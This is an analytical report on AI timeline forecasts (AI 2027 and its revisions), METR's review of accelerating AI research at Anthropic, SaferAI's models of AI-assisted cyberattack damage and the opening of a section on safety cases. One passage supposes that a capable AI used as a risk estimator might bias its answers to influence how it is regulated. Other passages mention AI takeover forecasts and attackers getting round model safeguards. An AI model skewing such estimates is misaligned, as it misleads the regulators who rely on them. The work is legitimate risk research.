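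The AI Futures Project answered, much as Carlsmith had, that people's choices are bets either way. Anyone who pays for law school, for example, is betting that AI will not soon transform legal work. The project added that "extreme uncertainty" is not enough to decide what to do, because someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in any of the next thousand years would prepare very differently from someone who gives a little weight to the AI company researchers who expect it within a few years. It would rather start from an explicit model and adjust it by judgement than rely on judgement alone.

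Corrections to the model, though, cut the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%, which shows how little anyone could rely on the original figure. The change would not matter to a student who would avoid law school given a 10% chance, but one who would avoid it only if the chance was above 50% would have had a reason to withdraw in April 2025 and a reason to enrol again after the code was fixed. Publishing the model did at least make the corrections possible, because outsiders could check the code for errors.

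### How newspapers reported a revision

In December 2025 the project replaced the simulation with the AI Futures Model, which also covers what happens after AI has automated coding. At the start of 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the mistakes in these reports by newspaper.

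The Guardian, the Daily Mirror and the magazine Inc implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The Guardian, the Mirror, the Independent and the Washington Post compared the authors' old most likely year with a different kind of figure from the new model. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability does not pass 50% until 2029. A newspaper that printed "2027" one year and "2029" the next would be reporting a two-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

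The same four newspapers attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, but the website was showing results for Lifland's settings. The mix-up was serious because in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Kokotajlo's median did move later after publication, from 2028 to the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

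### Grading the story, and two updates

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

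The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged within categories first, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the average. A plain average of the 15 is 75%, and their median is 84%. The time horizon score depends on which version of the April 2025 forecast is used. Progress was 104% as fast as a central trajectory from the model, but 66% as fast as the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

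In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought their forecasts forward in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Their milestone was now the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had continued to grow quickly with new models. According to Understanding AI, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, could do tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, twice the time horizon of the best model two months earlier.

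Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At his new estimate of a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings a simple exponential forecast forward by about six months. The change may have been sensible, but it was a judgement about what the trend means, and METR's measurements could not have shown whether it was right.

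By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found a method that depended less on this choice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* extrapolated "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

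The starting value for uplift is the weak point here. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average answer in an Anthropic survey was 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. After weighing several methods, Kokotajlo put his median for an Automated Coder at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. They also raised their estimate of the pace of events to between 70% and 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

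### What METR found at Anthropic

Three months later the authors changed their forecasts again, mainly because of a METR study. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal records and interviewing employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

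The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the ratio was 1.4.

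This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Evidence from the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration much more likely.

METR also guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details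 of possible bottlenecks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full version, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic said that the missing details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and agreed with many of its conclusions. His agreement carries some weight, since companies do not usually volunteer that they may be losing time to prepare for a danger. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement for the 80%, and the November forecast depends on that figure more than any other. If AI is causing the acceleration, better AI should cause more of it, but there would be no particular reason to expect an acceleration that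 came from hiring or a few good ideas to continue.

### The November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated on 10 November that METR's figures imply AI alone had raised the overall pace to 1.7 times its historical level. By this measure, reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had thought it was behind. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, had put the probability of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

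The authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They reached this view by several routes:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
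| Extend staff reports of how much faster AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can automate | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. They all rely heavily on data from one company or on METR's reading of those data, so an error there would affect several rows. For the last row, the authors also discarded nearly all of the model's runs and based the forecast on the few that remained. When they kept only runs that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They warned that the post might contain errors because they had hurried to publish it, and they had reached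 no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

Cotra roughly estimates that researchers' work would have to speed up about 10 times to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both computing power and better software, so if only software speeds up, it has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times faster. Finding those improvements takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays on its old path, output grows with the square root of the work, so the work has to speed up by 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 because good ideas also get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

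*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the assumption about experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for less of the acceleration.

Tadepalli's other objection concerns what happens after AI has automated AI research. The authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028. Many people with later dates expect a delay between automated AI research and that point, because AI would have to gather data in fields where experience accumulates slowly. METR studied how fast one company improves its models on well-specified tasks, so its findings should not change their minds about this delay. Other people have changed their forecasts a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly,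 There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

The next table lists the group's main forecasts by date. It uses the authors' current definition of "AGI", which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
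|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* team | AGI | Most likely year: 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median: 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | Median: 2031 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median: 2030 |
| April 2025 | Time-horizon simulation, Lifland's settings | Superhuman coder | Median: August 2027 (November 2029 after corrections) |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median: late 2029 |
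| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median: early 2032 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI | Median: December 2030 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | AGI | Median: January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median: mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median: November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | Median: January 2029 |
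| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | Median: January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | AGI | 35–65% before 2028 |

### The model as a forecast

Forecasters should revise their estimates when they learn something, so the causes of the changes in the table matter more than the changes themselves. The 27-month correction to the first simulation fixed errors and omissions in the model and did not reflect new events. New measurements explain much of the April 2026 change, but Kokotajlo's lower target also contributed. The November change came mostly from a single report.

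That report is also the worst result for the model so far. Events given less than a 4% chance sometimes happen, so one such surprise could be bad luck. But the model was built largely to forecast how much AI speeds up its own development, and its forecast of that quantity was badly wrong only three months ahead.

The medians also don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. In August Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A shift of a year or two in the median is small compared with that 43-year range. Anyone who planned around the median alone was relying on the part of the forecast that changed most often.

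If AI replaces human programmers in 2027, the first simulation will look impressive, and the version with the coding error will look better than the corrected one. A single outcome therefore cannot show whether the model's reasoning was sound. The November forecast should be easier to judge, because the authors expect a specific development before 2028. But their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and in the same post they urge the industry to pause. If companies pause, nobody will be able to score the forecast.

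### The story as preparation

*AI 2027* compares itself to war games about Taiwan. Officers who have played such a game should be less surprised by a real war, even though nobody expects the game to predict one. A story can prepare people in the same way even if its date is wrong, provided that it contains decisions they will actually face. *AI 2027* has done fairly well by this standard. Anthropic has used powerful models internally before or without releasing them, the models seem to be speeding up its research, and the company largely controls what outsiders learn about this.

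The story has also helped its authors notice where their hopes were weak. Lifland recalls that they tried for some time to write a good ending in which people had more than two or three months to solve alignment, but could not find one that seemed realistic given the competition between countries. Even the ending they published relies on the leading company having a few months to spare. When they graded the story in February 2026, they estimated that the leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, while the story had it three to nine months ahead. A company with so small a lead could lose it by slowing down alone, which makes an agreement between companies or governments more important. In mid-2026 the project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and the November update refers readers to it for the international agreement that should follow a pause.

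Almost a million people visited AI 2027's website in the first few weeks, and its authors gave talks at OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. This shows that the scenario reached people in power, but not that it changed any policy.

Focusing on one vivid story can make other futures harder to imagine, and experiments have tested how such stories affect people's estimates. AI 2027 offered prizes for rival scenarios to reduce this danger. The physicist who had criticised its model replied with a scenario called "Slopworld", but insisted it was not a forecast. Planners can use both stories to look for measures that would help in either, much as officials do with the sets of scenarios that governments publish.

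The year in AI 2027's title made the scenario less useful for preparation. When newspapers reported at the start of 2026 that the forecast had moved later, an official could easily have concluded that the danger had receded and put the plans away. By November the forecast for the critical developments was 2027 again, and that official would have lost ten months of preparation.

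## SaferAI's nine models of AI-assisted cyber attack

The forecasts around *AI 2027* are about when AI systems will reach certain abilities. People who protect a bank or a power station also need to know how much damage attackers could do with those abilities. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for estimating this. It tested the method on cyber attacks because criminals already use AI for them and some records of attacks without AI are available for comparison.

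AI companies mostly manage such dangers with capability thresholds. If a new model does well enough on tests of hacking skill, for example, the company adds safeguards before releasing it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that companies using these thresholds never estimate the harm itself. They want to be able to claim, for instance, with 90% confidence, that if a model scores above a certain level, expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that claim with a risk threshold like the one in American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

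### From a scenario to a sum of money

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate every factor for attackers who make no significant use of AI. This is the baseline.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each factor, such as the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
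5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if attackers had an AI with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The factors in the second step fit together in one formula:

Expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

An actor is a person or group that carries out this kind of attack. SaferAI separates the number of actors from the number of attempts because AI could bring in newcomers, make existing criminals faster, or both.

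The methodology paper's categories allow 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favoured attacks that had happened often and in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

### The ransomware model

SaferAI's most fully documented example is a ransomware attack on a small business. A gang of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data and encrypts its files. The gang then demands money to restore the files and keep the data private. SaferAI's baseline estimates are as follows.

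| Factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs carrying out this attack | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | No overall range given |
| Ransom per successful attack, averaged over victims who pay and those who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

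The ransom and the recovery cost together come to about $0.8 million, so the expected damage is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million per year

Recovery costs make up about four-fifths of this damage. A ban on paying ransoms would therefore directly remove only a small part of it, although it might discourage gangs from attacking.

SaferAI had little direct evidence for some of these inputs. To estimate the number of gangs, its researchers assumed there were 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by somebody else. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person gangs and that 40% of the gangs targeted companies of this size. They then assumed that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in by the route in the scenario, which left nine or ten gangs.

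The number of attempts is a compromise between three estimates. A gang's working hours would allow about 150 attempts a year, its reported successes imply 350, and collecting one ransom a month would take about 400. The estimate of 350 depends on a doubtful reading of the records. LockBit, a ransomware operation with 190 affiliates, had about 2,500 victims in four years, or roughly three successes per affiliate per year. SaferAI took three or four successes a year as the rate for one person and multiplied by ten, although its model counts a whole gang as one affiliate.

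If three or four is the rate for a whole gang, the same calculation gives about 35 attempts instead of 350. That is below the model's range and would reduce the estimated annual damage from $102 million to $18 million. Two convicted LockBit affiliates each carried out at least four to six successful attacks a year, which supports SaferAI's reading, but criminals who are caught may be unusually active. Outsiders can debate this rate because SaferAI published its reasoning for each number.

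SaferAI estimated the probability of success using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The ransomware model includes eleven of its fourteen tactics. SaferAI treated two, both concerned with preparation, as certain to succeed, and a gang must complete the other nine. If all nine had the same probability, each would need to be about 74% to give the overall probability of 6.4%. Raising each by ten percentage points would triple the overall probability to about 20%. An AI that helps a little with every step could therefore do more damage than one that makes a single step easy.

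Cybersecurity experts reviewed the baselines. To test this kind of review, SaferAI altered three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to one expert. The expert objected to all three. This shows that a careful reviewer can catch planted errors, but not that the other nine figures were right.

### Two benchmarks and nine experts

SaferAI chose two of more than twenty benchmarks as indicators of AI ability. Cybench consists of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, which SaferAI ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported through reward programmes. In October 2025, when SaferAI ran its final simulations, the best available scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

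SaferAI asked experts about particular tasks rather than scores, because they may not know what a score of 55% means for a criminal gang. For each task, it asked them to imagine an AI that could reliably solve that task and everything easier, but nothing harder. They then estimated the probability that a gang with full access to that AI would complete a given step of the attack. Each expert did this for ten factors and five tasks per factor, or 50 combinations. For every combination, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

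SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They made estimates separately, discussed them in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and made a second set. The work was so demanding that SaferAI asked human experts about only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on small businesses.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike quantities, cannot exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, which is reasonable, since nobody had seen criminals use such a system.

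Some answers were harder to defend. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts evidently made little allowance for their colleagues knowing something they didn't, though the outliers may have been right.

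### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI replaced the experts with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It instructed the model to answer as five security specialists, each with a detailed background. It prompted the model to analyse the benchmark task, propose a range, look for signs of over- or underconfidence and give a final estimate. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

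SaferAI also ran the language model on the small-business ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of the nine experts. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities were often lower than the experts', by as much as 70%.

These gaps compound because the formula multiplies the quantities. If the language model's figures for gangs, attempts and damage were each half the experts', its total would be one-eighth of theirs. In some of SaferAI's comparisons, the experts' estimate of how much AI would increase the total damage was more than ten times the language model's. Someone who saw only the close agreement on probabilities would greatly overestimate how closely the two methods agreed on the final estimate.

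The language model's five specialists also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. They may have been right to agree, but their agreement is weak evidence because they were all the same model with different instructions. Their uncertainty did not grow steadily with the ability of the imagined AI, whereas the humans' did. For some factors, the language model gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, although its instructions said that the AI could do both. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have helped them avoid this mistake.

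Murray and colleagues report more encouraging test results in the methodology paper. The estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks and changed sensibly when the researchers varied the attacker's skill or the target's defences. They also followed the trend and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. These are good signs that the language model understood the questions, but they don't show that its estimates were correct. Comparing them with the human answers can't show this either, because nobody knows whether the nine experts were right.

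Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper were interested in this approach because human experts are scarce and expensive, but some doubted that anyone had validated it. The paper adds that using AI to estimate the dangers of AI is somewhat circular. A more capable system might bias its answers if it recognised that they would affect how people regulate systems like it. Policymakers may also trust a panel of experts more than a language model, even if the model forecasts better. Jackson and colleagues suggest using language models alongside human experts.

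### Higher risk in seven of nine scenarios

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI: the best systems of October 2025, and a hypothetical system that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows the direction of change for the October 2025 systems. All its results come from the language-model estimators.

| Attacker | Target and type of attack | Expected damage with the AI of October 2025 |
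|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small and medium-sized firms: invoice fraud through deceptive emails | Higher (largest proportional rise) |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized organisations: data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms: stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Experienced gang | Banks and online businesses: overloading their services | Higher |
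| Experienced gang | Small firms: ransomware | Higher |
| Experienced gang | Large firms: ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state-level hackers | Smaller electricity company: disruption | Higher |
| Leading state-level hackers | Large electricity company: disruption | Higher |
| Top-priority state unit | Weapons manufacturer: espionage | Lower |

The two decreases are surprising, since an attacker who finds AI unhelpful does not have to use it. The language model's explanation was that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimators often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

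SaferAI's formula for the average of a quantity shows how this happens:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of gangs is at least 1, most likely 10 and at most 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If an estimator then gives a range from 5 to 15 with the same most likely value, the average falls to 10. The expected damage falls by about a quarter, although nothing in the estimates suggests that AI has discouraged anyone. The same effect may have reduced the increases in some of the other seven scenarios, so the "seven out of nine" result is less solid than it sounds.

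None of the four factors dominated across the nine models. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more costly. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest cause of change, partly because the language model predicted that more frequent attacks would attract the police. SaferAI also examined whether AI would let criminals move on to larger targets. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed results for electricity companies.

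The next table multiplies the most likely values for the small-business ransomware model. The first column of figures is SaferAI's baseline, and the other two use the language model's estimates.

| Factor | No AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11.0% | 14.1% |
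| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Annual damage | $102 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |

By this rough comparison, the AI of October 2025 multiplies the damage by about two and a half, mostly by making attempts more likely to succeed. But the simulation's most likely total with that AI is $103 million, almost exactly the baseline figure, so a reader comparing the two might conclude that AI made no difference.

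But the two figures measure different things. The baseline's $102 million is the product of the inputs' most likely values. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose 5th and 95th percentiles are $9 million and $1.7 billion. Such a peak can be far below the product of the most likely inputs. SaferAI compares averages instead, which is consistent but gives a few very large values a lot of influence over the result.

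Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They describe the results as illustrations rather than forecasts, and think the comparisons could help people decide which dangers to tackle first. Even the comparisons need care, because a company that ranked risks by these results would put AI-assisted ransomware against large firms near the bottom, possibly because of how the language model set its ranges. The results are also more than a year old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025.

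### Where the models are weakest

SaferAI uses two hacking benchmarks to represent everything AI might do for a criminal. Neither tests deception, yet the largest proportional rise was in email fraud, which depends on it. SaferAI also used Cybench to estimate how much ransom victims would pay, though it acknowledged that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. In such cases the experts or the language model had to guess the AI's general ability from an unrelated test, so the benchmark score contributed little to the estimate.

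The factors also depend on one another. SaferAI partly accounted for this by asking experts about each step assuming the previous one had succeeded. It also ran the simulation with one expert's answers at a time, so an expert who expected AI to be very useful contributed high values throughout. But it did not estimate the remaining correlations between its ten factors, and asking about all 45 pairs would have lengthened an already exhausting exercise.

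The number of attackers may depend on how often attacks succeed. In the baseline, a gang collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If AI doubled its success rate, its income would also double, which could draw other criminals into ransomware. If the number of gangs doubled too, total damage would be four times the baseline. The model does not measure this connection, a limitation acknowledged in the methodology paper.

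Defenders would respond too, but SaferAI held their defences constant because it expected attackers to adopt AI sooner. That assumption is plausible for small businesses over a few months but much less so over several years, because insurers, software companies and the victims themselves all have reasons to act. Attacks can also last days or weeks, during which both sides change their tactics. Jackson and colleagues suggest either updating such models often or simulating attackers and defenders who react to each other, although simulation would require many more estimates.

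Leaving out new criminals makes the estimate too low, and leaving out better defences makes it too high. The nine scenarios cover only some of the routes to harm, but that does not make the estimate for any one scenario a lower bound.

The formula is particularly unsuitable for attacks that nobody carries out today, because zero attackers multiplied by any uplift is still zero. An analyst would have to estimate the new number of attackers directly, without past cases to draw on. SaferAI also assumed that attackers could get full use of the AI, since people regularly find ways around the safeguards. If safeguards improve, the model will need another factor for the chance that attackers can get the AI's help.

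### Checking a model before the disaster

SaferAI can't compare its models with a record of AI-assisted catastrophes. As alternative tests, Jackson and colleagues discuss running a sensitivity analysis and checking whether the same factors come out as most important when different people supply the estimates. A model that fails these tests is too unstable to rely on, though one that passes may still be wrong.

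Modellers can also test individual parts of a model. According to SaferAI's methodology paper, one ransomware model predicts many more attacks per gang once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect security companies to notice an increase that large. But attacks could increase for other reasons while AI improves, so an increase would not prove that AI had caused it. If attacks did not increase, the result would be easier to interpret, provided that criminals had been able to use such an AI for long enough.

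The workshop participants expected the field to need several models. A company choosing between safeguards needs a model that shows where each safeguard would interrupt an attack. A regulator deciding whether a system has crossed a risk threshold needs a simpler model that is reliable near the threshold, and some of the same researchers have proposed a Bayesian network for that purpose. When several models address the same question, people can combine them as weather forecasters do, by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI catastrophes have no such record, so people would have to use judgement to set the weights.

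Jackson and colleagues think agreement between models on the order of the options may matter more than agreement on the total damage. This is often true, but agreement between models with SaferAI's structure can be almost automatic. Suppose one measure would cut the number of successful attacks by 30%, and another the damage from each attack by 20%. In any model that multiplies the four factors, the first measure reduces total damage more, whether that total is $100 million or $10 billion. The ranking comes entirely from the 30% and the 20%, so a second model of the same kind adds no support for it. Agreement from a model in which attackers and defenders react would be more convincing, because the measures might then have different effects.

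The total also matters when a decision depends on cost. If the 30% measure costs $50 million a year, it is not worth buying when annual damage is $100 million, but it is well worth buying when annual damage is $1 billion.

### Asking about the result directly

An analyst could avoid many of these problems by asking experts how much harm they expect overall if AI reaches a certain level. The experts could then allow for new attackers, better defences and unfamiliar attacks without anyone modelling each of them. But two experts who give different answers may be imagining quite different events, and nobody can see where their reasoning differs.

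The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, has published two reports of this more direct kind, which Murray and colleagues describe as related work. In one, Luca Righetti takes a hypothetical finding, such as AI raising by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and estimates how much this would increase the chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In the other, John Halstead and Righetti assess the risk from AI-enabled computer worms, programs that spread by themselves from one machine to another.

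SaferAI's formula doesn't suit some dangers, such as worms. Counting attempts makes sense for a ransomware gang, which chooses its victims one at a time, but a worm's creator might release it once and reach thousands of companies. If large outbreaks are rare, insurers also can't learn much from an average annual loss about how much money they would need after one. It is more natural to estimate directly how likely a large outbreak is and how bad it would be. SaferAI recognises a similar weakness in its results, because its experts gave ranges for average damage and may not have allowed enough for rare disasters.

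In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to about 0.4% if governments and companies also introduced stronger safeguards on AI models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

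Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests showed that an OpenAI model had already reached it in 2025. The conditional estimate was still useful despite this mistake, because an official could apply the 1.5% as soon as the test results came in. But experts who had underestimated what AI could do may also have misjudged the consequences.

It will take a long time to learn from experience whether these estimates are wrong. At 0.3% a year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is about 3%, and at 1.5% it is about 14%, so ten years without an epidemic would be likely under either estimate. The comparison of risk with and without the safeguards is easier to use, because an official who thinks all the experts' percentages are too high might still accept that the safeguards would remove most of the added risk.

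### Measuring uplift with volunteers

Researchers can sometimes measure uplift instead of asking experts to estimate it. They give people a task, allow some of them to use AI and compare the results. RAND ran such a trial with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Unlike benchmarks that test the AI alone, these trials show how people use AI, including whether they ask it the right questions and notice its mistakes.

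A trial's size limits the effects it can detect. Suppose researchers split 157 people into two roughly equal groups and give AI to one. If AI raised the success rate from 50% to 75%, they would probably detect the difference. If it raised the rate from 10% to 20%, they would expect about eight successes in one group and sixteen in the other. The margin of error on that ten-point difference would be about eleven points either way, so they could easily miss the doubling. Trials of this size are therefore better at measuring large effects on tasks that people fairly often complete than at measuring help with tasks that hardly anyone can do, which is often the help that worries governments most.

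Trials also apply only to the AI systems used in them, and much better systems may exist by the time the results appear. Researchers can't recruit a state's best hackers to spy on a weapons manufacturer, and volunteers may give up sooner than criminals who expect to be paid. Murray and colleagues consider controlled trials better where they are possible, but rely on experts and benchmarks because those can also cover future, more capable systems.

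The two approaches can support each other. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say they hope to publish predictions of trial results before the trials take place. If their experts predicted that AI would double the success rate at one step and a trial found almost no change, the researchers would have good reason to distrust the experts' answers about similar steps. But a trial could not correct the whole ransomware model this way, because a trial with volunteers cannot measure how many new gangs would form if attacks became easier.

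## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and METR's review

SaferAI's risk models estimate how much harm attackers could do with AI. A company that has built a new AI system faces the narrower question of whether that system is safe enough for a particular use, and it usually hopes the answer is yes. In August 2026 Anthropic published a long argument that its AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Two months later METR agreed with the conclusion as a best guess, but found much of the argument for it inadequate.

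### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this AI agent is safe enough to edit our company's code". Its writers divide this claim into sub-claims that would together establish it, and keep dividing until they can support each one with evidence such as test results. They also state their assumptions, for example that only employees will use the agent. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

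A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. Suppose one sub-claim is that the agent can't write working malicious code, and the evidence is that it failed every test. If an employee then gets it to write some, the sub-claim is false. A critic might instead point out that the testers gave up quickly. The sub-claim could still be true, but the test results would be weak evidence for it. Careful writers look for defeaters themselves, and either answer each one or admit that they can't.

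Risk modellers start from a source of danger and look for every route to harm, without knowing whether the total risk will be acceptable. Safety case writers know which conclusion they need, so they are more likely to stop looking once they have enough support for it. A risk model can therefore provide much-needed evidence that someone has searched widely for routes to harm and that the safety case covers the important ones. The tests behind a safety case may also help risk modellers estimate how often a safeguard fails.

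### The argument in Anthropic's report

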